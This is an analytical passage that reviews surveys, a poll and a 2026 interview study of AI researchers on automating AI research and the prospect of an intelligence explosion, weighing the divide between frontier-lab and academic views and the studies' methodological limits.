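O'Donovan and colleagues report that, in a 2025 survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is strong evidence that most of those members doubted one route to AGI, but weak evidence about whether they expected an intelligence explosion. A member could expect a new method to reach AGI and set off an explosion soon afterwards. Another could expect scaling to succeed and still think that a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion. Current methods might also automate most AI research without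 ever producing a system that matches people at everything.

Researchers separated these beliefs in a small poll. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results of the poll, which the technology news site Cybernews conducted among 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Just over half thought that AGI would require a fundamental discovery. But 26% said that recursive self-improvement already existed, another 21% expected it within two years, and only 3% (three people) said it would never happen.

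The poll defined recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. If "little" means almost none, the view of the 26% is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own data, in which Claude completed no research tasks autonomously, so they may have had a looser meaning in mind. The poll is weak evidence about how many researchers hold each view, because it included so few people and its definition was so open to interpretation, but it does show that a person can have doubts about AGI and still believe in self-improvement.

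### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews let researchers explain what they mean, but their samples are much smaller than those of surveys. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs and four others had done so before. Nine were at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofit organisations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

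Field and colleagues told participants that an intelligence explosion meant AI developing more advanced AI, "faster and better than the last time", until the process sustained itself without human help. The researchers described the result as exponential growth, although their wording fits super-exponential growth better. Two participants could therefore have agreed that an explosion was possible while imagining different patterns of growth.

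Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 expressed both views. These views are compatible, because the most common worry, found in 18 transcripts, was that automated research would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner, which could happen with a large but temporary speed-up. Some of the 16 may also have named an obstacle to explosive growth without believing that it would prevent it.

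Participants mostly raised familiar obstacles. Eleven brought up computing power and five brought up data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. The student added that models tend to learn what is typical in their data instead of what is exceptional. Two participants said the difficulty is in checking ideas, because AI can already produce any number of them.

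Only two people clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, though the paper reports elsewhere, somewhat inconsistently, that all but one acknowledged the possibility of autonomous improvement. Most of the disagreement was about how far and how fast the process would go. One lab researcher expected a threshold beyond which models could judge their own answers well enough to keep improving without people. Another thought that AI was already contributing to its own improvement and that the change would be gradual.

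Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of the research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. Their predictions diverged after that point. When asked what would change their minds, they named results that others could check. One professor wanted to see 10,000 lines of code without an error, and a doctoral student wanted an AI to propose a new way of training models after their initial training and show that it works at scale. A researcher at a nonprofit suggested that frontier companies measure directly how much AI speeds up their staff. Anthropic tried to do this in a March 2026 staff poll, but the poll relied on people's estimates of their own productivity.

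Outsiders may not see the answers to such questions. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on whether labs would release models capable of AI research, half expected labs to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected public release. (The paper's abstract gives a different count, with 17 of 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly keep such systems to themselves.) Participants disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines" that AI development must not cross, but almost all favoured measures that would make the labs' progress more visible.

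### The divide between labs and universities

The clearest difference Field and colleagues found was between researchers at frontier labs and academics. The lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. Academics' views varied more, and several thought major obstacles remained. All the lab researchers reported regular discussions of recursive self-improvement at work, which their leaders encouraged. Academics had often given it little thought, and one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers considered the problem at all.

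People on each side had explanations for the difference. A former lab researcher attributed it to first-hand experience. He said people inside the labs remember how weak the systems were two and four years earlier, and the arguments against further progress that "just turned out to be false". That experience is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will never manage some task, but a weaker reason to expect an intelligence explosion, because rapid progress can also come from more staff and chips.

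Lab participants also mentioned selection, since "deep believers" often leave universities to join the labs. This could produce a large gap even if working there changed nobody's mind. For example, if 30% of researchers believe in an intelligence explosion and believers are three times as likely as others to join a lab, 56% of new recruits will be believers.

More sceptical participants pointed to frontier labs' need for funding. Investors reward bold promises, whereas the reviewers who judge academics' work reward caution. This incentive is real, but it explains companies' public statements better than what their employees say in anonymous interviews. Employees might still come to believe the claims their company makes to investors.

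The remaining explanations concern universities. A professor said that scepticism is a cultural norm in academia, where people take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. Researchers in the field also remember decades of failed promises about AI. Another academic said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought academics feared losing their funding.

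Fear of ridicule probably wasn't the main reason few academics publicly endorsed the explosion argument, at least around 2016. If academics were only hiding their beliefs, confidential surveys should reveal many more believers. The 2016 survey was confidential and 82% of its respondents worked in academia, yet half of those who judged the argument called it unlikely. Fear of ridicule could still have a subtler effect by discouraging people from examining the idea closely enough to form a view.

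Forecasts of AI progress show a similar gap. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that a panel of experts expected slower progress than lab leaders such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who predicted AI better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Those forecasts are about dates, so they don't show that the panel rejected an intelligence explosion.

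The interviews provide little evidence about other countries, and Field and colleagues call their comparison speculative. A Chinese professor said that people on the social network Weibo did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, or thought it was years away, and that Chinese AI companies cared more about products that make money. Several participants with a European perspective, particularly on Germany and Britain, described similar scepticism, and one contrasted it with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset".

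In the 2016 survey, by contrast, respondents with first degrees from China expected high-level machine intelligence in a median of 28 years, compared with 76 years for those with first degrees from the United States. The surveys are nine years apart, and many of the Asian respondents no longer lived in Asia. The findings need not conflict, because people can expect human-level AI soon and still doubt that it will lead to an intelligence explosion.

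The study has limits that matter especially for the divide. Seven of the 25 participants came from searches for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight from conference workshops and ten from personal contacts or recommendations. The contacts included people from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study. People who had already thought about the subject were therefore more likely to be in the sample, although Field and colleagues looked for dissenters. One author categorised the transcripts alone, and he used Claude, a model made by one of the labs in the study, to help with the charts that compare groups. Nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way.

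The groups are also small. With only seven people at frontier labs, one person changing their mind would move that group's result by 14 percentage points. The groups differ in career stage as well as employer, since five of the nine academics were doctoral students and everyone in the lab group was a research scientist. The interviews can show that these people are divided and what they think caused the divide, but not how wide it is across the profession.

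### Researchers against futurists

In 2016, half of the conference authors who judged the explosion argument gave it at least an even chance, so the AAAI panel's division between sceptical researchers and futurists was too simple by then at the latest. By 2025, some of the people closest to the technology had adopted the futurists' language. One frontier lab researcher defended the word "singularity", "though it is mocked", because he could not see past the arrival of a system that improved itself so quickly. Vinge made the same point with his image of an event horizon.

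Views don't divide neatly between labs and universities either. One professor interviewed by Field and colleagues saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, while a lab researcher criticised the "all or nothing" view of self-improvement. More signatories of the September 2026 warning list a university than an AI company. Those listing a university include Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

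Saying that AI researchers reject the intelligence explosion is therefore as misleading as saying that they accept it. Most of those interviewed accepted that AI could help improve itself, but many doubted that the result would be explosive. They mainly cited computing power, data and the difficulty of choosing good experiments, and the thesis depends on these same factors. Surveys can show that informed people disagree about them, but resolving the disagreement requires measuring the research itself.
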